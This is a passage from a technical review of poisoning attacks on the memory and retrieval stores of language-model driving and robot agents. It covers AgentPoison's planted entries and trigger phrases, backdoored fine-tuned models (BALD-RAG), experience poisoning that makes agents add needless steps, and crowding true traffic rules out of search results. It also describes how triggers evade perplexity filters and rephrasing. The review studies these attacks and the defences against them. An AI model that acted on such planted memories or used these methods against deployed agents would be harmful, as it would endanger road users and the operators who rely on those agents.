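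One published example shows how a harmless entry becomes dangerous. In the stored scene, the car is stationary with a bicycle nearby, and the decision is to stay stopped. The live car is moving at about 5.8 metres per second when the trigger appears. The agent decides to stop, and the planner writes a path that ends roughly one metre ahead. Stopping in that distance would require braking at around 16 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road.

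The trigger may be easier to find than the false pattern because it is a sentence of advice in normal English, while Agent-Driver's keys consist mostly of speeds, positions and object types. Chen and colleagues tested defences that examine the live query, but did not test searching the store for unexpected sentences.

### Results on Agent-Driver

Chen and colleagues planted 20 entries among about 23,000, or 0.087% of the store, and used a trigger six word fragments long. They tested the agent on 250 scenes from nuScenes that were not in the store. One version of the agent used GPT-3.5 and the other used a small Llama 3 model with extra training for the task.

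They paired each model with two text encoders, which they trained on Agent-Driver's published data. The contrastive encoder learned to place matching texts close together and unrelated texts far apart. The end-to-end encoder was trained jointly with a language model to retrieve text that led to the right output. With either encoder, the wording of the scene description affects the search from the start. The first stage of Mao and colleagues' original search ignores wording, so the results apply to a version of Agent-Driver that is more exposed to this attack.

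The study counts a retrieval as successful only if every entry returned is a planted one. Agent-Driver uses a model to pick the most relevant of the returned experiences, so the attack could fail if even one of them is genuine. Meeting this strict condition also helps the attacker against defences that assess each retrieved entry separately and then combine the results.

| Model and retriever | Retrieval success | Target action once retrieved | Product of the two | End-to-end success | Normal accuracy, with planted entries and without |
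|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 80.0% | 68.5% | 54.8% | 56.8% | 91.1% / 91.6% |
| GPT-3.5, end-to-end | 84.4% | 64.9% | 54.8% | 59.6% | 92.0% / 92.7% |
| Llama 3, contrastive | 78.0% | 94.7% | 73.9% | 54.7% | 84.0% / 83.6% |
| Llama 3, end-to-end | 82.4% | 93.2% | 76.8% | 58.9% | 82.4% / 83.0% |

Normal accuracy is the share of queries without the trigger for which the agent chose the correct action. It changed by less than one percentage point in every version, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack.

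The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate of at least 80%, which matches the retrieval rate, and its introduction gives an end-to-end rate of 63%. Both figures are averages across a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that manages health records. For the driving agent alone, the end-to-end rate averages 57.5%.

The product column gives the share of cases in which every retrieved entry was planted and the agent then chose to stop. For GPT-3.5 with the contrastive retriever, the end-to-end rate, which is the share of cases in which the path went wrong, is two points higher than the product. The path therefore went wrong in some other way in at least about five of the 250 scenes.

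For Llama 3 the difference is reversed. The agent chose to stop after a fully poisoned retrieval in about 74% of cases, but only 55% of all cases counted as end-to-end successes. So in at least 19% of cases, the agent chose the attacker's action but the path stayed within the permitted deviation. Some of the human drivers in the recordings may also have been stopping, or moving so slowly that a stop barely changed the path.

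### What the end-to-end rate measures

Chen and colleagues mention collision as an example of the final effect that the end-to-end rate should capture. For Agent-Driver, however, they count deviation from the path that the human driver took. An attack succeeds when

$$\frac{1}{T}\int_{t}^{t+T}\lVert\hat{\zeta}(s)-\zeta(s)\rVert^{2}\,ds>\tau$$

where ζ̂ is the planned path, ζ is the recorded one, T is three seconds and τ is a fixed threshold. In words, the planned car must on average be too far from where the human driver was. The paper's list of settings gives no value for τ. The test is open-loop, so no vehicle behind the car ever had to react to the stop.

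A planner also strays from the recorded path without any attack, because a human driver may reasonably choose a different path or because the planner makes a mistake. The paper reports no end-to-end rate for the unattacked agent, so the 56.8% figure has no baseline.

The same experiment compared AgentPoison with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an older method for finding strings that make a language model produce a chosen output. GCG does not try to influence retrieval, and its retrieval rate was only 18.5%, but its end-to-end rate was 37.8%. Chen and colleagues also damaged AgentPoison's trigger by inserting random letters or rewording it, which lowered retrieval. All the figures below are for GPT-3.5 with the contrastive retriever.

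| Test | Retrieval success | Target action once retrieved | Product | End-to-end success | Excess over the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 18.5% | 76.1% | 14.1% | 37.8% | 23.7 points |
| AgentPoison, letters inserted in the trigger | 46.9% | 64.2% | 30.1% | 45.0% | 14.9 points |
| AgentPoison, trigger reworded | 66.0% | 65.1% | 43.0% | 49.7% | 6.7 points |
| AgentPoison, trigger intact | 80.0% | 68.5% | 54.8% | 56.8% | 2.0 points |

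The less often retrieval succeeds, the more deviations remain that it cannot explain. A rough model fits this pattern. Suppose the path deviates in a share a of the cases counted in the product, c, and in a share b of all other cases. The end-to-end rate is then

$$ac+b(1-c)$$

The GCG row and the last row give a ≈ 0.78 and b ≈ 0.31. With these values, the formula predicts 45.3% for the inserted letters and 51.3% for the reworded trigger, both within two percentage points of the measured rates. Its prediction for AutoDAN, another comparison attack, is four points too low. On this estimate, about three in ten paths deviated without the planted entries taking over the retrieval and producing a stop.

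Ordinary planning error probably does not explain all of that. When Chen and colleagues had a language model rephrase the whole query before the agent read it, GCG's end-to-end rate fell to 13.2%. Rephrasing should not remove the agent's ordinary errors, so the rate without an attack is probably no higher than about 13%, unless rephrasing also improved the planning.

The rest could come from the inserted text disturbing the planner directly, or from retrievals in which only some of the entries were planted, which the strict definition counts as failures. The attack as a whole seems to raise deviations by more than 40 points, but the experiment does not show how much of that increase comes from the planted entries. To separate the effects, Chen and colleagues would have needed two more runs, one with neither trigger nor planted entries and one with the trigger and a clean store.

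In *FuncPoison*, Long and Li (2025) report a rate measured without an attack. Their own attack targets the descriptions of an agent's software tools, but for comparison they also ran AgentPoison on Agent-Driver, using GPT-3.5 and recorded nuScenes driving. They count an attack as successful if the planned path strays beyond a threshold at any moment or leads to a collision.

| Attack | Average path error | Collision rate | Success, 3-metre threshold | Success, 6-metre threshold |
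|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 m | 0.25% | 15.5% | 2.5% |
| GCG | 1.85 m | 0.35% | 18.5% | 5.6% |
| AgentPoison | 8.47 m | 3.56% | 80.6% | 50.6% |

At the three-metre threshold, almost one unattacked path in six counts as a successful attack. AgentPoison exceeds the unattacked rate by 65 percentage points at three metres and 48 at six, while GCG exceeds it by only about three at either threshold. Collisions were much rarer than deviations. AgentPoison multiplied the collision rate by about 14, but more than 96% of the attacked paths hit nothing. The collision rate is also a poor estimate of crash risk, because the recorded cars cannot brake or swerve in response to the stop.

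There is reason to be careful about treating these figures as an independent replication. Long and Li's three-metre success rates closely resemble the retrieval rates that Chen and colleagues had published, although the two measure different things. Both are 18.5% for GCG and 43.2% for a third attack called BadChain, and for AgentPoison they are 80.6% and 80.0%. The resemblance may be a coincidence. The six-metre rates, path errors and collision rates have no such counterpart in the earlier paper.

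### Other retrievers and smaller attacks

An attacker who does not know which encoder a car uses would have to optimise the trigger on another one. Chen and colleagues tried this with five open encoders, and also tested the triggers on an OpenAI encoder whose parameters are private. They report that the triggers generally transferred well on Agent-Driver, and best between encoders with the same kind of training.

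This seems to conflict with Chang, Bao and colleagues' finding that a retrieval prefix built for one small open model rarely worked against OpenAI's encoder, but the two attacks work differently. A prefix has to resemble a query that the attacker does not control. In AgentPoison, the same unusual phrase appears in both the planted key and the live query, and most encoders are likely to place texts that share such a phrase close together.

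Chen and colleagues also report an average retrieval rate of 62.0% with a single planted entry and a trigger four word fragments long, and 79.0% with 32 planted entries and a one-fragment trigger. Neither figure measures an attack that combines a single entry with a one-fragment trigger. The 62.0% figure is also hard to reconcile with the strict definition of success. If the retriever returns three experiences, as in Mao and colleagues' example, one planted entry cannot fill all three places. The test must have returned a single entry or used a looser definition, and Chen and colleagues do not explain which.

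### Filtering and rephrasing the query

Chen and colleagues tested two defences applied to the live query before the agent uses it. A perplexity filter rejects text that is too improbable under a language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the coherence loss, and a value of 15 corresponds to the average uncertainty of choosing among 15 equally likely text fragments. Query rephrasing uses a language model to reword the query without changing its meaning, to try to break up a carefully chosen trigger phrase.

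| Defence | GCG, end-to-end | AgentPoison, retrieval | AgentPoison, end-to-end | Normal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 80.0% | 56.8% | 91.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 4.6% | 72.3% | 47.2% | 74.0% |
| Query rephrasing | 13.2% | 78.4% | 50.0% | 92.0% |

Both defences work well against GCG, whose strings are visibly garbled, but poorly against AgentPoison. The coherence loss explains much of the difference under the filter. Queries with AgentPoison's trigger had an average perplexity of 14.8, compared with 36.6 when Chen and colleagues optimised the trigger without that loss. Leaving it out raised the end-to-end rate by only about one point, so an attacker can use it to evade the filter with little loss of effectiveness.

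The filter also reduced driving accuracy without the trigger by 17 points, presumably because it rejected many harmless queries. Scene descriptions full of coordinates are already unusual text, so a threshold that catches a fluent trigger will also catch some of them.

Rephrasing did not reduce accuracy, but it preserves meaning. Because the encoder places texts by meaning, a reworded trigger can still end up near the planted entries. Results on the health-record agent suggest that this depends on the trigger. Rephrasing lowered that agent's end-to-end rate from 58.3% to 17.0%, possibly because the paraphrase dropped or changed the trigger, which was only two fragments long and had little connection with the task.

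### The trigger must reach the live query

All of AgentPoison's success rates assume that the trigger is present. In the formula from the previous section, the chance of retrieval therefore needs another factor. If T stands for the trigger appearing in the query, and planted entries rarely come up without it, then

$$P(R\mid E)\approx P(T\mid E)\times P(R\mid E,T)$$

In the experiment, retrieval of the planted experiences succeeded for about 80% of queries containing the trigger phrase. If, hypothetically, the phrase appeared by chance in one query out of 500, retrieval would succeed on only 0.16% of all queries. This low rate would not matter to an attacker who wants to stop one particular car at a particular moment and can make the phrase appear then.

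In *MEMSAD*, Gowda (2026) measured the trigger's effect on retrieval in general-purpose agents with a memory. The retriever returned a planted entry for 25% of queries without the trigger and for every query with it. Gowda counts a success when the results include at least one planted entry, so these rates are not comparable with Chen and colleagues' 80%. Gowda also notes that the attacker needs some control over the query as well as access to the memory, for example through the agent's user interface.

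In the Agent-Driver experiment, the researchers inserted the trigger phrase into the scene description themselves. Object detectors and motion sensors produce that description, and nothing in front of the car would make them output a sentence of advice. The phrase could more plausibly reach other agents. The query in the Lexus that Cui and colleagues fitted out includes the passenger's spoken request, and an image-reading model like DriveReg's could copy words from a sign.

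A speech recogniser can mishear a word, and an image-reading model may paraphrase the text it reads. Tests with damaged triggers give some idea of how such changes affect retrieval. Three random letters cut retrieval from 80.0% to 46.9%, because they can change several word fragments at once. Rewording the trigger reduced it to 66.0%, and an extra word made almost no difference.

If an attacker can put text in front of the agent, poisoning the store may be unnecessary. The signs that Burbano and colleagues designed usually succeeded against a GPT-4o driving agent with no access to any store. Poisoning is more complicated but may still be useful, because its trigger can be a harmless-looking phrase. A check for hostile commands would pass the phrase, because examples that the agent already trusts imply the instruction to stop. No published experiment compares the two approaches on the same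 driving agent.

An attack can also work without a trigger phrase. *GhostWriter*, the attack in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), plants memories that resemble common requests, such as sending an email, and takes effect when the user makes one. The attacker doesn't have to control the query, but can't choose when the attack happens.

AgentPoison faces a different problem with agents that edit their own memories. *MemPoison* (2026) argues that earlier attacks fail when an agent selects which memories to keep, and the same difficulty arises if a summary leaves out the trigger. Agent-Driver stores its experiences without selecting or summarizing them.

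### Tests on newer models

GPT-3.5 and the small Llama 3 model were weak by the standards of 2026, and a more capable model might notice that a stop makes no sense. In *BackdoorAgent*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran AgentPoison on models released in 2024 and 2025. Their driving task is closed-loop, and the attacker again aims to cause unsafe control, such as a sudden stop. Clean accuracy is the share of tasks that the agent completed safely when it was not under attack.

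| Model | Clean accuracy | AgentPoison success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.5% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 48.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.5% | 95.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 44.5% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.4% | 78.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 54.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.4% | 31.5% |

Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 mini completed more of the tasks than GPT-4o mini but was just as vulnerable. The attack worked less often on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, but still succeeded in about a third of cases.

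These rates are better evidence of whether a model follows poisoned text than of whether a retriever would return it. Feng and colleagues' framework can insert the poisoned text directly into the retrieval step's output, which would bypass the retrieval problem that AgentPoison's trigger optimisation is meant to solve. This may be why PoisonedRAG, a simpler attack, did much better than AgentPoison on Gemini 3 Flash (80.0% against 48.8%).

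Most of the driving agents also failed around half of their tasks without any attack, and Feng and colleagues do not report how often an unattacked agent stopped suddenly. The sample appears to be small, at about 41 attacked cases per model, since several of the success rates are exact multiples of 1/41 (39.0% is 16 out of 41, and 82.9% is 34 out of 41). With so few cases, the ten-point difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could easily be chance, while the gap between either of them and GPT-5 mini is too large to be.

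## Stored entries that look correct and still cause harm

A reviewer who checks every stored entry for errors would catch a false traffic rule, but could miss an entry that makes the agent drive badly. For example, Chen and colleagues planted entries in Agent-Driver that recorded a decision to stop, and stopping was correct in every scene the entries described. An accurate entry can also cause harm because of the model that reads it, or because the agent reuses it in a situation it does not fit.

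### Accurate knowledge and a tampered model

*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack called BALD-RAG, in which the attacker supplies both the language model and the stored text. The attacker fine-tunes a general model, training it further on driving examples, some of which pair certain unusual words with a bad decision. The attacker then publishes the model on a public platform, where its accuracy gives developers good reason to choose it. On lane-choice questions from the Highway-env simulator, GPT-3.5 with retrieval was right 77% of the time before fine-tuning and 100% of the time after either honest fine-tuning or the attacker's version.

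The attacker also adds an entry to the retrieval store. The entry describes a specific road situation and recommends the right action, but it contains the trigger words. When the car meets a similar situation, the retriever returns the entry because the descriptions match. The trigger words then set off the behaviour the model learned during fine-tuning.

This division of work suits both components. The retriever compares whole descriptions, so a detailed scene affects the ranking far more than a few odd words do. A model can learn to react to exact words more reliably than to a type of scene. Unlike a PoisonedRAG text, a BALD-RAG entry does not have to make the model accept a false claim. The attacker can also target a new situation by writing a new entry, without retraining the model. Because the retrieved text contains the trigger words, the attacker does not have to get a phrase into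 a scene description that sensors produce, which AgentPoison requires.

In one published example, the agent must choose the lane with the longer time to collision. The stored entry contains an error about which lane the car starts in, but it correctly recommends a lane with 7.7 seconds over one with 4.8. In the live scene, the left lane has 1.2 seconds and the right lane has 4.2. The tampered model chooses the left lane, and its output gives the false reason that the left lane's time is longer.

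Jiao and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. It succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases on Highway-env. On a test based on nuScenes, it succeeded in 35.5% of cases overall, but in 100% of those where the retriever returned a planted entry. Jiao and colleagues attribute the difference to how specific the planted situation was. The Highway-env entries described a particular make and colour of car with its hazard lights on, while the nuScenes entries described a bin in the road, a small detail in a long street description.

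The second test had only 31 cases, so 35.5% means that the retriever returned a planted entry in 11 of them. The rate was the same for all three models, presumably because they shared a retriever. Each model then made the attacker's decision all 11 times, but a model that did so only 76% of the time would still get 11 out of 11 in about one test out of 20. The store held only 28 entries, and three of them were planted. This is more than a tenth of the store, compared with less than a thousandth in the AgentPoison experiment. A full-sized store would probably contain more genuine entries that resemble the live scene, which would lower the retrieval rate.

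The attacked scenes in this test came from the CARLA simulator rather than from nuScenes recordings. GPT-4 wrote the scene descriptions from images and was instructed to mention the bin even if it could not see one, so the result does not show whether a car's cameras would detect it. In both tests, the success rate measures how often the agent made a wrong decision, not how often the car crashed.

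BALD-RAG works only if the attacker has also supplied the model. In untampered fine-tuned models with retrieval, the trigger words changed accuracy by at most four percentage points. An operator using such a model could therefore have the planted entry in its store and see almost no effect.

An attacker who controls the model could train it to react directly to a chosen scene, without changing the store. Jiao and colleagues also tested this attack, which succeeded in 36% to 86% of the nuScenes-based cases and 74% to 100% of the Highway-env cases. However, the models sometimes reacted to scenes that only resembled the chosen one, in up to 42% of such cases on Highway-env. Those mistakes could expose the attack, and changing the target scene would require more training.

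Jiao and colleagues also tried to dilute the planted entry by adding correct demonstrations to the model's input. PaLM 2 mostly returned to normal decisions with two of these, but GPT-3.5 still made the attacker's chosen decision almost every time with ten. Zhang and colleagues had found that extra correct passages greatly weakened ordinary poisoning, but that depends on the passages influencing the model's output. Retrieving more entries is therefore not a reliable defence for a tampered model.

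The other defence tests used a simpler version of the attack, in which the attacker puts the trigger words directly into the query. On the nuScenes-based test, a filter that removed the ten most out-of-place words reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 24%, but it also lowered normal accuracy from 74% to 64% and made each decision take about eight times as long. On Highway-env, further fine-tuning on clean data reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 58%. Fine-tuning on the trigger words with correct answers removed the backdoor completely, but a defender must discover those words first.

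### A plausible remark about the car

Eslami and Yu used Llama 3.1 for their case study and did not need to tamper with the model. In their design, a personal agent remembers what the driver wants and passes a summary to a second agent, which proposes a target speed. A rule-based safety check then approves or rejects that speed. Eslami and Yu added one remark to the personal agent's memory that advised a speed below about 45 km/h because of minor faults in the vehicle.

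The remark lowered the target speed in all eight driving scenarios, including urgent trips. Speeds of 80 to 90 km/h fell to between 30 and 60 km/h, and the safety check approved the new speeds because they were within its physical limits. Some were above the 45 km/h mentioned in the remark and others were well below it. The model seems to have treated the remark as a general reason for caution rather than as a limit, so a reviewer could not have predicted its effect just by reading it.

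Eslami and Yu's demonstration is small, testing one remark with one model. The agents produced target speeds, but no real or simulated vehicle drove at them. Eslami and Yu do not describe a search among competing memories, so the case study covers the model's response to the text but not the retrieval of that text.

Driving slowly is often the safer choice. On a street where people may step into the road, a car at 30 km/h can stop much sooner than one at 50. On a fast road, the danger comes from behind. Suppose a driver is approaching a slower car from behind at a speed difference of Δv, takes a time t to react, and then brakes at a rate b. To avoid a collision, the driver needs a gap of at least

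$$d=\Delta v\,t+\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2b}$$

A driver who is travelling at 90 km/h, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs a gap of about 5 metres to avoid hitting a car ahead at 80 km/h. If the car ahead is doing 40 km/h, the driver needs about 37 metres. That gap is easy to leave on a straight, clear road, but the driver may not have that much room after a bend, in fog, or when the vehicle in front changes lanes and reveals the slow car. A lorry needs a longer gap because it brakes less sharply.

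A check that considers only the vehicle's own acceleration and the distance to objects ahead will rate 40 km/h as safer than 80 on any road. To detect when driving slowly is dangerous, it would have to compare the proposed speed with the speed of surrounding traffic. A fixed minimum speed would not solve the problem, because a car with a real fault may have to drive slowly until it can leave the road. The car's diagnostics are better evidence of a fault than a memory of the driver's preferences.

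A safety test can miss the same problem. In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, Jia and Li (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on merging traffic in closed-loop tests in Highway-env. Without a memory, it avoided a collision in 51% of runs. A single sentence telling it to drive defensively and slow down when unsure raised that to 98%, because it then chose "slower" 99.9% of the time. A script that always chose "slower", with no language model, also scored 98%.

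If a test counts only collisions, a memory that makes the car overly cautious looks like an improvement. Jia and Li also used a stricter measure, which requires the car to finish in time and average at least 90% of the memory-free agent's speed. A set of rules that made the agent drive like the always-slower script scored zero on this measure. The script averaged 76 km/h and the memory-free agent 87 km/h, so the experiment does not show that driving at 40 km/h in fast traffic is safe.

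### Experiences that do not transfer

An agent can also learn a harmful lesson from an experience that was correct in its original context. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) built an attack called Obsessive Experience Poisoning that exploits this problem, and tested it on agents that solved school maths problems, answered medical exam questions and used software tools for everyday requests. None of the agents drove a vehicle, so any conclusion about driving is by analogy.

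The attacker has no access to the agent's memory and only sends the agent messages, as any user could. The messages contain ten worked cases of unusual problems for which an uncommon method is right, and describe a disaster that follows if the agent uses the ordinary method instead. The agent summarises the cases as a general rule, saves the rule and later applies it to ordinary problems.

In one example, the cases describe trips that ended badly because nobody checked the weather before booking. The agent writes a rule to check the weather before making any travel arrangement. When a user asks for a flight to an indoor business meeting, the agent looks up the forecast first. This check is sensible before a beach holiday, but here it wastes time and money.

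The table gives results for a simple agent using GPT-4o. The last three columns show the attack's success rate as Wang and colleagues added each part of the case. For maths and medicine, a success is a wrong answer the agent would not otherwise have given. For tool use, it is an unnecessary step.

| Task | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Problem only | Problem and solution | Problem, solution and disaster |
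|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 91% | 40% | 9% | 15% | 59% |
| Medicine | 87% | 43% | 5% | 10% | 52% |
| Tool use | 98% | 87% | 7% | 18% | 72% |

Correct but unusual cases had little effect until the attacker added an invented disaster. Eight of the ten cases also showed an ordinary or weaker method failing, and only two showed the uncommon method working. OEP is therefore better evidence that invented disasters distort the lessons an agent draws than that accurate experiences do.

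The stories were still hard to detect. On the maths task, Wang and colleagues had a language model check the inputs and memories for harmful or illogical content. With this check in place, four other attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time, but OEP succeeded 40% of the time. On tool use, OEP still succeeded 72% of the time after 50 further harmless requests.

More capable models were not safer. On maths, the attack succeeded 59% of the time against GPT-4o and 31% against the smaller GPT-4o mini. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models take in the warnings more readily and follow the resulting rule more closely.

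The attack worked best when every case in the batch came from the attacker, and was much weaker when the agent learned from a mixture of planted and ordinary cases. An agent might therefore be harder to mislead if it drew lessons from a week of normal trips rather than from each incident separately.

Wang and colleagues break the chance of a later failure into four factors:

$$P(\text{fail})\approx P(\text{rule saved})\times P(\text{rule retrieved})\times P(\text{method applied})\times(1-S)$$

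S is 1 if the borrowed method happens to work on the new task and 0 if it does not. The last factor makes these errors hard to find. A driving agent might cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry on an empty road, which may be the right choice there. If it saves the lesson "cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle", the lesson will work on many later occasions but fail when another car is coming the other way or when the stationary vehicle is a school bus. Ordinary testing may include only the occasions when it works. A valid traffic rule can cause the same kind of error when an agent applies it in the wrong place.

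OEP's cases arrive as text, whereas a driving agent's experiences come mostly from its sensors. To get such a lesson into a driving agent, an attacker would have to stage a real event or use a channel that accepts words, such as the spoken feedback that Cui and colleagues' Lexus saved after each trip. A real near miss might influence the agent's lesson as strongly as an invented disaster does, but Wang and colleagues did not test that.

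### Errors in memories that an agent writes itself

An agent that saves its own experiences, as DiLu does, can preserve an error even without an attacker. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that such agents save lessons based on their own judgement, without a separate check that the lessons are true. If the agent misjudges the cause of a crash, it will retrieve that mistaken explanation the next time it meets a similar scene.

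Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured the effect on Agent-Driver, using GPT-4o mini as the model. They started the agent with 180 human-driven experiences and ran open-loop tests on 2,000 recorded nuScenes scenes. For each scene, the agent retrieved one past experience and planned a path. A plan counted as successful if its average distance from the human driver's path was less than 2.5 metres.

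| What the agent saved | Entries at the end | Successful plans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 180 | 40.5% |
| Every plan | 2,125 | 32.5% |
| Plans that a language model approved | 1,161 | 37.0% |
| Plans close to the human driver's path | 1,178 | 50.9% |

The two filters let in almost the same number of entries, but their success rates differed by 14 points, so the quality of the saved plans mattered far more than the quantity. The better filter compared each plan with what the human driver did, which isn't possible when a car is driving itself. A real car could use the language-model filter, but that filter gave worse results than saving nothing.

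Xiong and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call experience-following. The more closely a new scene resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output, whether good or bad. When the agent saves a new plan based on a bad one, the error becomes an example for later scenes.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this builds up. Suppose the agent makes an error in 10% of scenes when its retrieved example is correct and in 70% when the example is wrong. It saves every plan, and each round of driving uses examples from the round before. If a share e of the examples is wrong, the share of errors in the next round is

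$$e_{\text{next}}=0.1(1-e)+0.7e$$

The error rate is 10% in the first round, when the store is perfect. It rises to 16% in the second round and about 20% in the third, and eventually settles at 25%. A filter that rejects half of the wrong plans and none of the correct ones would lower the final rate to about 15%, which is still worse than using only correct examples.

To check this explanation, Xiong and colleagues repeated the runs with the same retrieved scenes but replaced the agent's saved plans with the human drivers' paths. These corrected runs did better, and their advantage grew over time when the agent had saved everything or relied on the language-model filter, as expected if errors accumulate.

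Deleting bad memories depends on the same judgement as saving good ones. Xiong and colleagues tried removing entries that had often led to poor plans. When they judged the plans by comparison with human driving, success rose slightly, from 50.9% to 51.8%. When they used the language model's evaluations instead, success fell from 37.0% to 34.0%, perhaps because useful examples were removed.

A deliberate attack could also be harder to clean up if an agent copies a planted experience and saves the result, because removing the planted entry leaves the copy in place. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that general-purpose agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that one wrong lesson does more damage the longer an agent stays in service, because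 the lesson can affect thousands of later decisions.

Stored memories can cause harm even when no one has tampered with them, if the agent happens to learn the wrong habits from its first few drives. Jia and Li built their own version of DiLu's memory and filled it in turn from ten different sets of eight simulated drives. Without a memory, the agent avoided collisions in 51% of merging runs. With a memory, it avoided them in 67% of runs for one set of drives, but in only 11% to 37% for the other nine.

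Jia and Li also had a language model condense each set of drives into at most eight rules. With these rules, the collision-free rate ranged from 3% to 98%, depending on the set. The large effects occurred with a small, older model. Llama 3.3 70B avoided collisions in at least 90% of merging runs with or without a memory, so a memory could improve its rate by at most 10 percentage points.

Some systems correct or test a lesson before saving it. *LimSim++* (2024), a driving simulator for language-model agents, uses expert experience to correct wrong decisions before storing them as examples. *XMind* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) automates the testing in simulation, using an agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra in Highway-env. After a dangerous moment, the system returns to the saved traffic scene and tries each available action in four versions of it, three with altered vehicle movements. It saves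 the event only if at least one action left a way to avoid a collision in all four versions and another left no way to avoid one in at least two.

The agent completed 83% to 93% of its simulated drives without a collision, on average 6.6 percentage points more than the strongest rival. Simulated trials could filter out a lesson that worked only because of how the other cars happened to move. But each trial lasts four seconds and changes only the surrounding vehicles, so it would not reveal that a lesson learned on a dry road fails on ice. Guo and colleagues evaluated the system on ordinary simulated traffic and on recorded high-risk events, but not on planted memories.

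## False and misapplied traffic rules

Turning right at a red light is usually legal in Boston and usually illegal in Singapore. A driving agent that looks up traffic law depends on its retrieval store for such differences, so this manoeuvre is a convenient test of what happens when a stored rule is false, missing or written for another jurisdiction.

According to Cai and colleagues, Massachusetts allows a turn at a red light if no sign forbids it and the driver yields to people on the crosswalk. Singapore's traffic-sign rules, published on Singapore Statutes Online, bar vehicles from passing the stop line at a red light. A sign at the junction can allow drivers to turn after stopping, but a red arrow still prohibits the turn.

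A right turn in Singapore also differs physically from one in Boston. Under Singapore Statutes Online's *Road Traffic Rules* (1981), vehicles keep to the left, and a driver turning right moves to the centre of the junction and waits until it is safe to turn. The turn crosses oncoming traffic, as a left turn does in Boston. An agent that followed the Boston rule word for word in Singapore would attempt a far more dangerous manoeuvre than the one Massachusetts permits.

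### Three failures that follow from DriveReg's design

Cai and colleagues report no poisoning test of DriveReg. The possible failures below come from analyzing its published decision procedure, which cannot show how often they would occur.

DriveReg outputs only the candidate actions that break none of the mandatory rules or guidelines it retains from the search results. If the model applies this procedure literally, adding a rule or guideline can only remove actions from the output, and removing one can only have the opposite effect.

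Suppose the car is at a red light in Boston, the crosswalk is empty and the route goes right. DriveReg considers turning right at the current speed, while accelerating and while slowing down. A planted rule that bans turns on red throughout the city makes all three non-compliant, so the output is empty. The published list of actions does not include waiting, and the decision rule does not specify what the car does in this case. If it waits for a green light, the false rule does little harm. A false ban on turning right at that junction at any time would be worse, because the car could wait there indefinitely.

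A false guideline rules out an action just as a false statute does, so the planted text does not have to look like law. A reviewer would also find a driving norm in the Boston store harder to check than a statute, which has an official text.

In Singapore, the attacker could instead delete the red-light rule. The model would then retrieve no rule against the right turn, and the procedure would label the turn compliant. The model's general knowledge may prevent this, since GPT-4o judged most actions in Singapore correctly without retrieved rules, but that knowledge will not cover every local rule.

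A planted permission changes nothing under the literal rule, because no action can break a permission. It works only if the model treats it as an exception to a prohibition, and models do use retrieved text that way. In the 2024 version of their paper, Cai and colleagues give the example of a left turn on red from one one-way street into another. The model judged the turn illegal without retrieved rules and legal once it had the Massachusetts provision that allows it. It also judged overtaking at an intersection legal until it received the city's ban. Both provisions were genuine and corrected the model, but a false provision could change its verdict in the same way.

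The attacker can also leave the true rule in the store and crowd it out of the search results. DriveReg passes five sentences to the model. If the red-light rule ranks r-th among the genuine sentences, the attacker needs 6 − r planted sentences that score higher than it, which is five if the rule ranks first and two if it ranks fourth. The planted sentences can all be true, so a fact-checker would approve them. For example, five rewordings of the duty to yield to pedestrians would fill the list.

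Because DriveReg's second search pass ranks sentences separately, a single planted paragraph that survives the first pass could supply all five.

### A measured case of crowding out

The closest experiment on rules that govern autonomous agents concerns military robots. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues attacked a system they had introduced in *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026). The system stores 60 rules, 20 each on workflow, rules of engagement and the machines' capabilities. When an operator gives a command, such as to secure a set of gates, the retriever returns the three rules most similar to it. Llama 3.2 uses these rules to assign tasks to three drones, two ground vehicles and a robot in the Gazebo simulator.

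The attacker can add rules and knows which encoder the system uses, but does not see the operator's commands. Solanki and colleagues therefore filled each planted rule with words that appear in many kinds of command, which moves the rule's embedding closer to the average command embedding. Each rule directs all the machines to a single gate.

A single planted rule reached the model's input for 17 of the 20 test commands. When five planted rules made up 7.7% of the store, they accounted for an average of 2.65 of the three rules retrieved per command, so the model received about one genuine rule for every three commands. This is the crowding out derived above for DriveReg. It would probably be harder to achieve on the road, because a driving agent's queries vary much more than these 20 commands, which all concern the same few gates, and because DriveReg searches a much larger collection.

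Solanki and colleagues count a mission as a failure if a planted rule reaches the model's input. They do not report how often the machines went to the wrong gate, so the 85% is a retrieval success rate, not an end-to-end one.

Their detector, CLD-KB, checks each retrieved rule in two ways and blocks it if either check fails. One check uses a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that learns a boundary around examples of a single kind, in this case the genuine rules. The other compares the rule with the three categories. For each category c, it finds the distance d(r, c) from rule r to the nearest genuine rule in that category, and calculates

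$$\text{spread}(r)=\max_c d(r,c)-\min_c d(r,c)$$

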